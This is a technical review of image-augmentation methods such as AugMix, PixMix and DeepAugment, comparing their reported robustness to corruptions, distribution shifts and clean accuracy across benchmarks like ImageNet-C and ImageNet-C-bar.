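PixMix takes less computation than AugMix. AugMix applies six operations on average, and up to nine, to make one mixed image, while PixMix applies one or two. *IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023), a successor to PixMix, reports that one pass through the data on a ResNet-18 took 4% longer than the baseline with Mixup, 15% longer with PixMix and 27% longer with AugMix.

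### Results on corruptions and renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They left out AugMix's consistency loss, which needs at least three times the memory per batch.

| Test | Baseline | Mixup | AugMix without its loss | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, error | 26.4% | 21.0% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C, error | 50.0% | 48.0% | 35.4% | 30.5% |
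| ImageNet-C, mCE | 78.2% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 65.8% |
| ImageNet-R, error | 63.8% | 62.3% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet-P, mean flip rate | 58.0% | 54.3% | 52.7% | 51.1% |

PixMix has the best score in every row, but AugMix was tested without its consistency loss, which matters. In AugMix's original experiments, the full method lowered the mCE by 12.2 points, almost the same as PixMix's 12.4, and its flip rate of 37.4% was far below PixMix's. This comparison is rough because the two papers use different baselines and training lengths. It suggests that PixMix roughly matches full AugMix on ImageNet-C with much less compute, but that PixMix's predictions are less stable.

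PixMix still beat AugMix in later reruns, though by a smaller margin. Huang and colleagues trained four kinds of network three times each on CIFAR. Their average error on CIFAR-100-C was 33.4% with AugMix and 30.3% with PixMix, and results varied by only about 0.2 points between runs. On ImageNet-C, their mCE was 68.5% with AugMix and 65.4% with PixMix.

The main comparison leaves out some of PixMix's competitors. In a separate table of noise-based methods, Hendrycks and colleagues report an mCE of 65.4% for EDSR, one of the two networks used in DeepAugment, slightly better than PixMix's. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, training on stylised images beat PixMix by 1.6 points and Noise2Net beat it by 2.5. PixMix's own gain there was 3.7 points, which is modest for a method that improves so much on corruptions.

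### Which corruptions improve

The average on ImageNet-C hides large differences between corruptions. The table gives the corruption error, relative to AlexNet:

| Corruption | Baseline | AugMix without its loss | PixMix | PixMix's gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (average of three types) | 79% | 70% | 52% | 27 |
| Contrast | 75% | 59% | 53% | 22 |
| Snow | 80% | 73% | 62% | 18 |
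| Frost | 78% | 74% | 64% | 14 |
| Fog | 69% | 58% | 58% | 11 |
| JPEG compression | 78% | 72% | 70% | 8 |
| Pixelation | 76% | 73% | 69% | 7 |
| Defocus blur | 79% | 72% | 73% | 6 |
| Brightness | 62% | 58% | 56% | 6 |
| Motion blur | 81% | 74% | 77% | 4 |
| Zoom blur | 80% | 71% | 77% | 3 |
| Elastic stretching | 88% | 85% | 85% | 3 |
| Glass blur | 90% | 88% | 88% | 2 |

PixMix helps most on corruptions that cover the object, such as noise, snow or frost, and least on those that blur or distort the image. This fits the method, since blending in a fractal adds detail but doesn't blur the detail already there. AugMix, which imitates blur by mixing shifted copies of an image, does better on defocus, motion and zoom blur. About two thirds of PixMix's lead over AugMix comes from the three noise types, and its lead on the other 12 corruptions averages only 2 points.

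PixMix's training probably included contrast changes, which makes its gain on contrast less conclusive. The recipes Hendrycks and colleagues published for PixMix enable all the operations, including the four that AugMix excludes because they overlap with the test corruptions, but the PixMix paper describes its augmentations as non-overlapping.

This overlap seems to account for little of the overall gain. Soklaski and colleagues found that adding the same four operations to AugMix barely lowered its error. PixMix's additive formula also multiplies each pixel's distance from mid-grey by $a$, which changes the contrast, so the network would be trained on contrast changes even without the extra operation.

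### Testing the complexity explanation

Hendrycks and colleagues tested what the mixing set contributes by changing or removing it and retraining the network on CIFAR-100. The 300,000 photographs in the table come from the web, and FractalDB is a set of black-and-white fractals generated by formula.

| What PixMix blends in | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 50.0% |
| Altered copies of the photograph only | 34.1% |
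| Copies and images from an untrained generator network | 37.3% |
| Copies and random overlapping squares | 36.2% |
| Copies and random textures with the statistics of natural images | 36.1% |
| Copies and 300,000 photographs | 34.5% |
| Copies and FractalDB | 33.9% |
| Copies and colour fractals | 32.3% |
| Copies and feature visualisations | 30.3% |
| Copies, colour fractals and feature visualisations (PixMix) | 30.5% |
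| Colour fractals and feature visualisations only | 31.1% |

PixMix gets most of its gain without fractals. Mixing a photograph with altered copies of itself lowers the error by 15.9 points, and adding the full mixing set lowers it by another 3.6. The mixing set alone works nearly as well as both together, so either source of variety can largely replace the other.

Using squares, random textures or generator images as the extra pictures gave a higher error than using no extra pictures, perhaps because they took the place of more useful altered copies. Only colour fractals and feature visualisations clearly improved on using the altered copies alone. Hendrycks and colleagues take this ranking as a sign that structural complexity is important.

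The ranking supports that explanation only weakly. The PixMix paper did not measure the complexity of any set, and the sets also differ in colour, contrast and how carefully people selected the pictures. Photographs are highly organised by any ordinary standard, yet adding 300,000 of them did not lower the error. Feature visualisations also beat fractals, which are the standard example of structural complexity. They did so on ImageNet-C too, where the mCE was 68.2% with fractals alone and 64.3% with feature visualisations alone.

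Two results are evidence against the idea that feature visualisations help by passing on what other networks have learned. The visualisations in the ImageNet test just mentioned came only from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the same architecture and data as the network under test. On CIFAR-100, visualisations that the network produced of its own units during training gave an error of 31.4%, nearly as low as with the ready-made ones.

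In *MoireDB*, Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025) tested much simpler pictures. Some of the DeviantArt fractals are under copyright, so they wanted a replacement that a formula could generate. Each of their images superposes one to three sets of concentric rings, whose brightness rises and falls with distance from the centre, and overlapping sets produce interference fringes. Using 14,230 of these images in PixMix's pipeline gave an error of 30.9% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 33.3% for the colour fractals and 30.3% for feature visualisations. Their fractal result is a point worse than the one in *PixMix*, so such figures can shift that much between experiments, but the rings clearly did no worse than the fractals.

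The rings are organised, so they don't rule out that some structure is necessary, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that more complexity is better. The results for single corruptions also suggest that different patterns teach different things:

| CIFAR-100-C error on | Colour fractals | Feature visualisations | FractalDB | Rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 43.4% | 31.2% | 52.0% | 38.6% |
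| Glass blur | 60.4% | 45.8% | 64.1% | 39.8% |
| Fog | 26.9% | 27.1% | 22.1% | 28.2% |

Of the four sets, FractalDB performs worst on noise and glass blur but best on fog, so no single ranking of the sets from simple to complex could explain both results.

The choice of pictures matters even less when the mixing is more varied. Like AugMix, IPMix (Huang and colleagues) averages several chains, each of which uses either ordinary operations or mixing with fractals. It can mix the whole image or just a patch, by adding, multiplying, or copying randomly chosen pixels from the second picture. Across six mixing sets, including FractalDB and random squares, its error on CIFAR-100-C stayed between 28.4% and 29.2%, whereas the sets differed by as much as 7 points in PixMix's pipeline. IPMix's error was 31.0% when it could only add and multiply, and 28.7% when it could only copy random pixels. Randomly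 copied pixels look much like impulse noise, which is one of the test corruptions, so part of IPMix's improvement may come from this similarity.

### Fractals on part of the image

Later methods still use fractals, and some place them more selectively. According to the review of earlier work in *InstructMixup* (2026), *DiffuseMix* overlays a fractal on a blend of the photograph and an AI-generated version of it. *InstructMixup* criticizes such methods for treating the whole image alike, regardless of content. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) go further in *S²-FracMix*, arguing that fractals over the whole image disrupt its content and reduce robustness. Their method blends fractals, at a weight of 0.2, only into patches that contain the most eye-catching parts of the photograph.

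They support this placement with a test on clean photographs of cars, where accuracy was 92.8% with fractals in the patches and 92.3% with fractals everywhere. They did not include PixMix in their comparison on corrupted images. Their ResNet-18 had an error of 46.2% on CIFAR-100-C, while the one Huang and colleagues trained with PixMix had 31.4%. The training set-ups differ, but a gap of about 15 points makes it unlikely that spreading fractals over the whole image harms robustness to corruptions.

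## How far the robustness carries beyond the standard test corruptions

AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix all do well on ImageNet-C, but their gains may be specific to that test because some of their training images resemble its corruptions. AugMix's overlays, for example, look similar to blur. If this similarity accounts for the gains, a network trained with these methods may be no more accurate than one trained without them on corruptions that the benchmark leaves out.

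Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) investigated this objection in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They first trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on one kind of simple image operation, and tested them on motion blur. Networks trained on operations that move pixels did much better than the baseline, while those trained on colour operations did no better.

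### Measuring the similarity of augmentations and corruptions

To measure visual similarity, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a baseline Wide ResNet. Altering an image changes the values in this layer. They described each transformation $t$ by the average change it causes over 100 images:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h(t(x))-h(x)\bigr]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of the layer's values for image $x$. Two transformations are similar if their average changes are close together.

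An augmentation method produces many different transformations, and their average says little about which corruptions the network will handle. Mintun and colleagues showed this by training on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the average of the mixture moved steadily away from impulse noise, but the network's error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. A few similar training images were enough. They therefore proposed the minimal sample distance, which uses only the closest of many sampled augmentations:

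$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\,\bigl\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\bigr\rVert$$

$A$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations, and the second term is the average position of the corruption. Suppose the layer had only two values, and a corruption changed them by (3, 0) on average, while three sampled augmentations changed them by (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, −2). The average of the augmentations, (0, 0), is 3 away from the corruption, but the closest augmentation, (3, 1), is only 1 away, so the minimal sample distance is 1.

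Mintun and colleagues trained a network on each of the 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations and compared its errors on CIFAR-10-C with the subset's minimal sample distance to each corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, so networks trained on subsets closer to a corruption usually had lower error on it. Adding solarise, which creates bright pixels, brought a subset closer to impulse noise, and adding horizontal shifts brought it closer to motion blur. The measure worked poorly for brightness.

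Adding a few operations similar to the corruption lowered the error much more than adding many dissimilar ones raised it. This helps explain why broad mixtures such as AugMix do well, since they are more likely to include an operation similar to any given corruption.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If similarity matters this much, a method should lose some of its advantage on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the 10 furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They set the severities so that a baseline network would have about the same error rate on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at the augmentation methods' results.

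The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50, without division by AlexNet's errors. The last column divides the gain over the baseline on ImageNet-C-bar by the gain on ImageNet-C:

| Method | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
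| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| ANT, 3 × 3 variant | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Every method lost part of its advantage over the baseline on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian was barely better than the baseline. Estimates of how much of their gain ANT and DeepAugment kept are rougher, because those networks came from the original papers and had different training settings.

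AugMix and DeepAugment still lowered the error on ImageNet-C-bar by 5.3 and 6.7 points, so Li and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this study as finding that such augmentations work well only because they resemble ImageNet-C.

However, most of these remaining gains come from three of the ten corruptions: blue noise, single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves. On the other seven, the average gain was only 1.1 points for AugMix, 0.2 for DeepAugment and 2.0 for the two combined. These seven include broad, cloud-like noise, a checkerboard of blanked-out squares, and bright sparkles. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise is conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise and suggest that their measure may have missed this similarity.

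They also tested five robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two did worse by 1.1 points or less, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. One of the five, the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a billion Instagram images, had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar. The ResNet-50 with both DeepAugment and AugMix was 2.9 points behind it on ImageNet-C but 9.1 points behind on the new set. Whether DeepAugment appears to match a huge amount of extra data therefore depends partly on which corruptions are in the test.

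### PixMix on ImageNet-C-bar

In the later *PixMix* paper, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that PixMix reduced error on ImageNet-C-bar from the baseline's 61.0% to 44.3%. This 16.7-point gain is much larger than any in the table above, although the baselines differ. It also exceeds PixMix's gain on ImageNet-C, where mCE fell by 12.4 points and plain error by less.

This is weaker evidence of general robustness than it looks, because Mintun and colleagues chose their corruptions to differ from ImageNet-C, not from fractals. Many of these corruptions lay a pattern over the photograph, as PixMix does in training. One of them, plasma noise, usually comes from a fractal algorithm. Feature visualisations from early layers often show repeated stripes or dots, which resemble the single-frequency noise and sine-wave corruptions. The concentric rings that Matsuo and colleagues blended in place of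 fractals are even closer to the sine waves.

PixMix's mixing set thus probably resembles several of the new corruptions. Comparing the set's minimal sample distance to each corruption with the gain on that corruption would show how much the resemblance matters. Until that is done, the result shows only that PixMix handles overlaid patterns well, not that it is robust to unfamiliar corruptions in general.

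### Photographs of real changes

Synthetic corruptions might also differ from what cameras actually produce. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes, and compared them with ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs:

| ResNet-50 training | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 58.7% |
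| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| Style transfer | 61% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 59% | 54.8% |

The methods rank in much the same order on both tests, so simulated blur is a useful guide to real blur. But the gains are much smaller on real photographs. AugMix lowered the error by 11 points on simulated blur and by 4.3 on real blur. Pretraining on more data helped only about half as much as AugMix on simulated blur, but nearly as much on real blur, where it lowered the error by 3.9 points. A larger network, ResNet-152, also reached 54.3% error. With only 1,000 images, differences of a point or two could be chance.

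Hendrycks and colleagues also built a dataset of shopfronts from Google Street View, in which the classifier names one of 20 types of business. The training images came from the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019, all from a new camera system. Four test sets each changed one factor:

| Training | Old camera | 2017 | 2018 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.6% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 56.7% |
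| Speckle noise | 29.5% | 29.2% | 29.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 31.3% | 30.2% | 31.2% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 31.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.7% | 55.4% |

Changing the camera or the year hardly affected the baseline's error, so there was little for augmentation to correct. Moving to France doubled the error, and no method had much effect on that increase. AugMix was slightly better than the baseline under every shift, but it was also slightly better on shopfronts from the training setting. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shopfronts and buildings are designed differently, and none of these augmentations imitates such differences.

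A third dataset, DeepFashion Remixed, tests robustness to changes in how a photograph shows clothing. The network must identify every type of garment in a picture and is scored by mean average precision (higher is better). The training images show clothes at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back, and without zoom. Eight test sets change the size, the amount hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. The average score was 55.1% for the baseline, 56.3% with DeepAugment, 57.1% with style transfer and 57.3% with AugMix.

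AugMix gained 2.2 points on the changed images but 2.8 points on images like the training ones, so it did not make the network more resistant to the changes. When clothes took up little of the picture, AugMix matched the baseline, and style transfer and DeepAugment did slightly worse. Style transfer helped more when objects hid much of the clothing, raising the score from 41.2% to 43.2%. Random erasing, which blanks out rectangles in the training images to imitate this, reached only 42.6%.

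### Appearance, shape and pose

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, separated these factors more carefully. They searched the web for images of ten kinds of object, such as cars and chairs, and kept images in which only one thing was unusual. For occlusion, they pasted animals, plants and people over ordinary photographs. The table gives classification accuracy for a ResNet-50, along with detection scores (mean average precision) for Faster R-CNN, a network that locates objects as well as naming them:

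| What is unusual | Classification, baseline | AugMix | PixMix | Detection, baseline → PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.9% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 40.6% → 42.0% |
| Weather | 71.5% | 74.5% | 75.6% | 28.3% → 34.7% |
| Surroundings | 65.1% | 66.8% | 66.9% | 27.0% → 31.3% |
| Occlusion | 58.5% | 59.7% | 59.8% | 10.0% → 18.5% |
| Texture | 67.6% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% → 38.0% |
| Shape | 68.7% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 34.9% → 37.4% |
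| Pose | 76.1% | 76.2% | 76.0% | 30.4% → 32.4% |

In classification, AugMix and PixMix helped most with weather and hardly at all with unusual shapes or poses. Zhao and colleagues conclude that augmentation improves robustness to changes of appearance but can reduce robustness to changes of geometry. Their claim about geometry holds for style transfer, which lowered classification accuracy on unusual shapes by 3.1 points, though it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. With AugMix and PixMix, accuracy on unusual shapes and poses changed by at most 0.3 points, about the variation between training runs.

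Whether a change affects appearance only partly predicts whether the augmentations help. Unusual texture is a change of appearance, yet AugMix slightly lowered classification accuracy on images with unusual texture, and PixMix barely raised it. In detection, PixMix improved the score for every factor, including shape and pose. The benefit evidently depends on the task as well as the type of change.

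### Images selected because networks fail on them

For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of objects in unlikely settings, such as a bench in a swimming pool, or with unlikely textures or materials. They kept only images that four existing models had all misclassified, and people then checked that the object was recognisable. The final set has 4,835 images, more than three quarters of which have unusual backgrounds.

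A baseline ResNet-50 classified 10.2% of these images correctly. Accuracy was 10.1% with ANT, 9.4% with DeepAugment, and 8.8% with either stylised images or AugMix. All four methods improved mCE on ImageNet-C by 3 to 11 points, but those gains did not carry over to these images.

This test is especially severe because one of the four models used to choose the images was a ResNet-50, and another ResNet-50 is likely to share its weaknesses. The results therefore show that these augmentations do not fix such failures, but they are weak evidence about unusual backgrounds in general. Hendrycks and colleagues had found much the same on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy only from 2.2% to 3.9%, while pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised it to 11.4%.

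Training on images with the right kind of variety did help on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ImageNet plus generated images that were easy for the four models. Accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9% on ImageNet-D and from 21.5% to 26.1% on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with controlled changes such as different backgrounds. The gain on real photographs shows that the network did not merely learn to recognise the generator's style.

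### Vision transformers and web-trained models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks trained or pretrained on ImageNet. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Wang and colleagues found that transformers had the lowest mCE among networks trained only on ImageNet, although robustness improved little beyond about 100 million parameters. But Zhao and colleagues found that a transformer and a ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy on their unusual photographs.

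Augmentation can still improve a transformer trained on ImageNet. *MergeMix* (2025) tested DeiT-Small, a fairly small transformer, with increasing amounts of each image hidden. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training photograph into another and mixes their labels, raised accuracy from 75.5% to 80.2% on whole images and from 67.9% to 72.9% on images with half their area hidden. The gains were almost equal, so the network became better overall but hardly more resistant to missing parts. *FastDINOv2*, which trains a transformer with patches of noise, did improve robustness, but mainly to noise.

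Training data from the web already contains many of ImageNet-C's corruptions, so Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six artificial distortions that are rare on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs. Others cover it with geometric shapes or small image patches, or break it into bent vertical lines. Models classify each image into one of 16 broad classes.

The best model, a large transformer from the EVA family, reached 67.5% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best of 19 human participants. The rankings of 40 models on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so the two tests agree on the order of about five in six pairs of models. ImageNet-C results therefore still partly predict robustness to stranger distortions, but they can't replace a direct test of it.

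Li and colleagues report no results for networks trained with AugMix, DeepAugment or PixMix. The nearest comparison is a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe that includes strong random augmentation. Its accuracy on LAION-C was 19.9%, compared with 20.0% for a DenseNet-161 trained with a standard recipe, even though the ResNet-50 was almost four points more accurate on clean ImageNet. The networks differ in design, so this is only weak evidence that general augmentation does not prepare a network for LAION-C's distortions.

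Li and colleagues showed that a large pretrained model can benefit from training on the distortions it will be tested on. They took a transformer pretrained on two billion web images and fine-tuned it on photographs with LAION-C's own distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with patches. Because the experiment was designed to check that the distorted images still contained enough information, it was not a fair test of robustness. Whether broad augmentations would help such a model with distortions it had not seen remains open.

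Augmentation remains central to research on smaller networks. In 2026, Yang and colleagues still described it as a dominant approach that consistently improves corruption robustness, but the improvement is much more consistent on the standard corruptions than on the wider tests.

### Which changes augmentation helps with

Hendrycks and colleagues were partly responding to Taori and colleagues, who had concluded that robustness to synthetic corruptions does not carry over to natural changes. The evidence is mixed. AugMix and DeepAugment helped with real blur and with the paintings and toys in ImageNet-R, but barely helped with several synthetic corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar.

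Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness gains carry over when a real change looks like the alterations used in training. This explains the results better than dividing images into synthetic and natural. Overlaid copies and blended patterns share some features with blur, snow and fog. AugMix can rotate or slant a flat picture, but it cannot show the other side of a car, redesign a French shopfront or move a bench into a swimming pool. Networks need other training images to handle those changes, as the fine-tuning experiment on ImageNet-D illustrates.

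How far the robustness carries is still known only approximately. Mintun and colleagues measured the similarity between augmentations and corruptions only for synthetic corruptions, and judging similarity by eye after seeing the results makes it too easy to fit the explanation to them. A stricter test would first measure the distance from each augmentation to a set of real photographs, then check whether that distance predicts the gain in robustness.

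## How often accuracy on clean images improved

Training on noise often makes a network less accurate on clean images, but the papers that introduced AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix reported that all three methods lowered the clean error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The reductions were at most 1.5 percentage points, and some of the augmented networks had more training than their baselines.

### Reported changes in clean error

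The table's figures for PRIME and NoisyMix come from *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which measured the accuracy of 56 existing ResNet-50 networks. The other figures come from the papers that introduced the methods. Each row compares a method with the baseline from the same study. The shopfront rows use test images from the same countries, year and camera system as the training images.

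| Test and network | Method | Baseline | With method | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AugMix | 23.9% | 22.4% | −1.5 | *AugMix* |
| | AugMix without its loss | 23.9% | 22.8% | −1.1 | *PixMix* |
| | PixMix | 23.9% | 22.6% | −1.3 | *PixMix* |
| | DeepAugment | 23.9% | 23.3% | −0.6 | *The Many Faces of Robustness* |
| | DeepAugment with AugMix | 23.9% | 24.2% | +0.3 | *The Many Faces of Robustness* |
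| | PRIME | 23.8% | 23.0% | −0.8 | Krumpl and colleagues |
| | NoisyMix | 23.8% | 22.9% | −0.9 | Krumpl and colleagues |
| | Stylised images | 23.9% | 25.4% | +1.5 | *The Many Faces of Robustness* |
| | Stylised images, second version | 23.9% | 27.2% | +3.3 | *AugMix* |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt-101 | DeepAugment with AugMix | 20.7% | 20.1% | −0.6 | *The Many Faces of Robustness* |
| CIFAR-10, All Convolutional Network | AugMix | 6.1% | 6.5% | +0.4 | *AugMix* |
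| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | AugMix | 5.8% | 4.9% | −0.9 | *AugMix* |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | AugMix | 5.2% | 4.9% | −0.3 | *AugMix* |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | AugMix | 4.3% | 4.2% | −0.1 | *AugMix* |
| CIFAR-10, wider Wide ResNet | AugMix without its loss | 4.4% | 4.3% | −0.1 | *PixMix* |
| | PixMix | 4.4% | 4.2% | −0.2 | *PixMix* |
| CIFAR-100, wider Wide ResNet | AugMix without its loss | 21.3% | 20.6% | −0.7 | *PixMix* |
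| | PixMix | 21.3% | 20.3% | −1.0 | *PixMix* |
| Shopfronts, ResNet-50 | AugMix | 27.2% | 26.6% | −0.6 | *The Many Faces of Robustness* |
| | DeepAugment | 27.2% | 30.5% | +3.3 | *The Many Faces of Robustness* |
| | Stylised images | 27.2% | 29.9% | +2.7 | *The Many Faces of Robustness* |

Very small differences in accuracy mean little, because ordinary networks can differ by 0.3 points without any special augmentation. Krumpl and colleagues tested a network adversarially trained with an attack strength of zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Its accuracy was 75.9%, against 76.2% for their baseline. If changes of up to 0.3 points count as ties, the table contains 11 gains, 5 ties and 5 losses. This count is rough because many rows share a baseline.

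AugMix has the most consistent record, with five gains, three ties and one loss. On CIFAR-10, its mean error over four networks fell from 5.4% to 5.1%, but most of that drop came from DenseNet. The result for ResNeXt changed by only ten of the 10,000 test images. AugMix's one loss was on the All Convolutional Network, the least accurate of the four.

Training on stylised images raised clean error in all three rows. For the second ImageNet version, Hendrycks and colleagues used milder stylisation and trained the network from scratch, and clean error rose even more. DeepAugment's effect on clean accuracy varied most, from a gain of 0.6 points on ImageNet to a loss of 3.3 on shopfronts. Its distortions may make the lettering on shop signs hard to read, but the experiment did not test this.

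Krumpl and colleagues measured accuracies within about 0.1 points of those in the original papers for AugMix, DeepAugment, their combination and PixMix. This confirms the reported accuracies but is weaker evidence of what caused them, because the study compared existing networks instead of retraining them under equal conditions.

### Extra training on ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues trained with AugMix for 180 passes through ImageNet but did not state in *AugMix* how long they trained the baseline, so AugMix may have had the advantage of longer training. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) adapted the same set-up and gave its usual training length as 90 passes. If the baseline had 90 passes, AugMix had twice as many. AugMix's consistency loss also roughly tripled the computation in each pass. AutoAugment, which also had 180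 passes, reached a clean error of 22.8%. AugMix's error was only 0.4 points lower than that, but 1.5 points lower than the baseline's.

For *PixMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues trained an already trained ResNet-50 for another 90 epochs, explaining that regularisation methods may need longer to converge. Their baseline has the same 23.9% clean error as the standard networks in the other papers, which suggests that it did not have the additional training.

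The other augmentations in that comparison support this suspicion:

| Method | Clean error on ImageNet | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.9% | 78.2% |
| AutoAugment | 22.4% | 73.8% |
| Cutout | 22.6% | 76.9% |
| PixMix | 22.6% | 65.8% |
| Mixup | 22.7% | 72.7% |
| AugMix without its loss | 22.8% | 71.0% |
| CutMix | 22.9% | 77.8% |

These six methods alter images in very different ways, but their clean errors differ by only half a point. Cutout, which only blanks out a square, did as well as PixMix. Two years earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in *AugMix* that nobody had shown Cutout to help at the scale of ImageNet. The simplest explanation is that much of the improvement came from the additional passes.

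Krumpl and colleagues give a more direct measurement of the effect of training length. They tested two PixMix networks, labelled as having 90 and 180 passes, which reached accuracies of 77.4% and 78.2%. With the same augmentation, the longer training added about 0.8 points, more than half of PixMix's original gain over the baseline. Modern recipes that combine long training with several other techniques bring a ResNet-50 to about 80%, so a 76% baseline is far below the network's best.

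DeepAugment raises a similar problem. Its distorted copies triple the number of training steps in each pass, so a model trained with them would get more training than one trained without them, even if both made the same number of passes.

A baseline trained for the same number of steps would show how much of each gain comes from augmentation. The result could still depend on the number of steps chosen, because a network usually needs longer to learn from augmented images, while one trained without augmentation may stop improving sooner. The fairest test would be to train both at several lengths and compare their best results.

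### Equal training on CIFAR

The CIFAR experiments in *PixMix* do have equal training lengths. Every Wide ResNet trained for 100 passes:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean error | CIFAR-100 clean error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.4% | 21.3% | 50.0% |
| Cutout | 3.6% | 19.9% | 51.5% |
| AutoAugment | 3.9% | 19.6% | 47.0% |
| CutMix | 4.0% | 20.3% | 51.5% |
| Mixup | 4.2% | 21.1% | 48.0% |
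| AugMix without its loss | 4.3% | 20.6% | 35.4% |
| PixMix | 4.2% | 20.3% | 30.5% |

PixMix appears to improve clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues tried nine combinations of its two main settings, and clean error stayed between 19.7% and 20.3%, below the baseline's 21.3%. Its 0.2-point gain on CIFAR-10 is small enough to be due to chance.

Cutout and AutoAugment lowered clean error more than PixMix on both datasets, but they did little or nothing to improve accuracy on corrupted images. PixMix is therefore a good choice for someone who wants robustness without losing clean accuracy.

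The choice of mixing set also affects clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, mixing in ordinary photographs gave a clean error of 19.6%, equal to AutoAugment's, but fractals gave 20.3% and feature visualisations 21.5%. Feature visualisations were the best mixing set for corrupted images but left the network slightly less accurate than the baseline on clean ones.

This trade-off did not appear on ImageNet. Clean error there was 22.0% with fractals alone and 22.1% with feature visualisations alone, compared with 22.6% for the standard mixture of the two.

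### A re-test with equal numbers of passes

Yoo and Yoon trained the baseline and the augmented networks for equal numbers of passes on four datasets. They included Tiny ImageNet, a much smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet, and two other augmentations. RandAugment applies random image operations at one shared strength, and StyleAug repaints images in random styles. The table gives the change in clean accuracy in percentage points, so positive numbers are improvements:

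| Method | ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 69.48% | 64.74% | 90.25% | 64.82% |
| AugMix | −0.15 | +0.34 | +5.35 | +5.58 |
| PixMix | −2.62 | +2.23 | +5.50 | +9.86 |
| DeepAugment | −4.43 | +4.76 | −9.33 | −15.57 |
| RandAugment | −0.63 | +5.35 | +5.52 | +9.38 |
| StyleAug | −15.13 | −14.14 | +0.34 | −26.06 |

Every method lost clean accuracy in Yoo and Yoon's ImageNet experiment. This seems to contradict the founding papers, but the training was quite different, with a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50 and only 50 epochs. Yoo and Yoon also ran this experiment only once, whereas their other corruption results are averages over three runs. The baseline is sound, since its 69.5% accuracy is about usual for a ResNet-18.

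A short training schedule handicaps strong augmentation, whereas the additional passes in *PixMix* favored it. The AugMix result is particularly hard to interpret because AugMix also failed to improve robustness in this experiment. Error on ImageNet-C was 69.34% with AugMix and 69.37% without it, although the original paper reported a large gain. AugMix's loss of 0.15 points on clean images is too small to matter.

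The losses in clean accuracy for PixMix and DeepAugment are more informative, because these networks did become more robust, with ImageNet-C error falling by 7.9 and 12.7 points respectively. With a small network and short training, both methods improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy.

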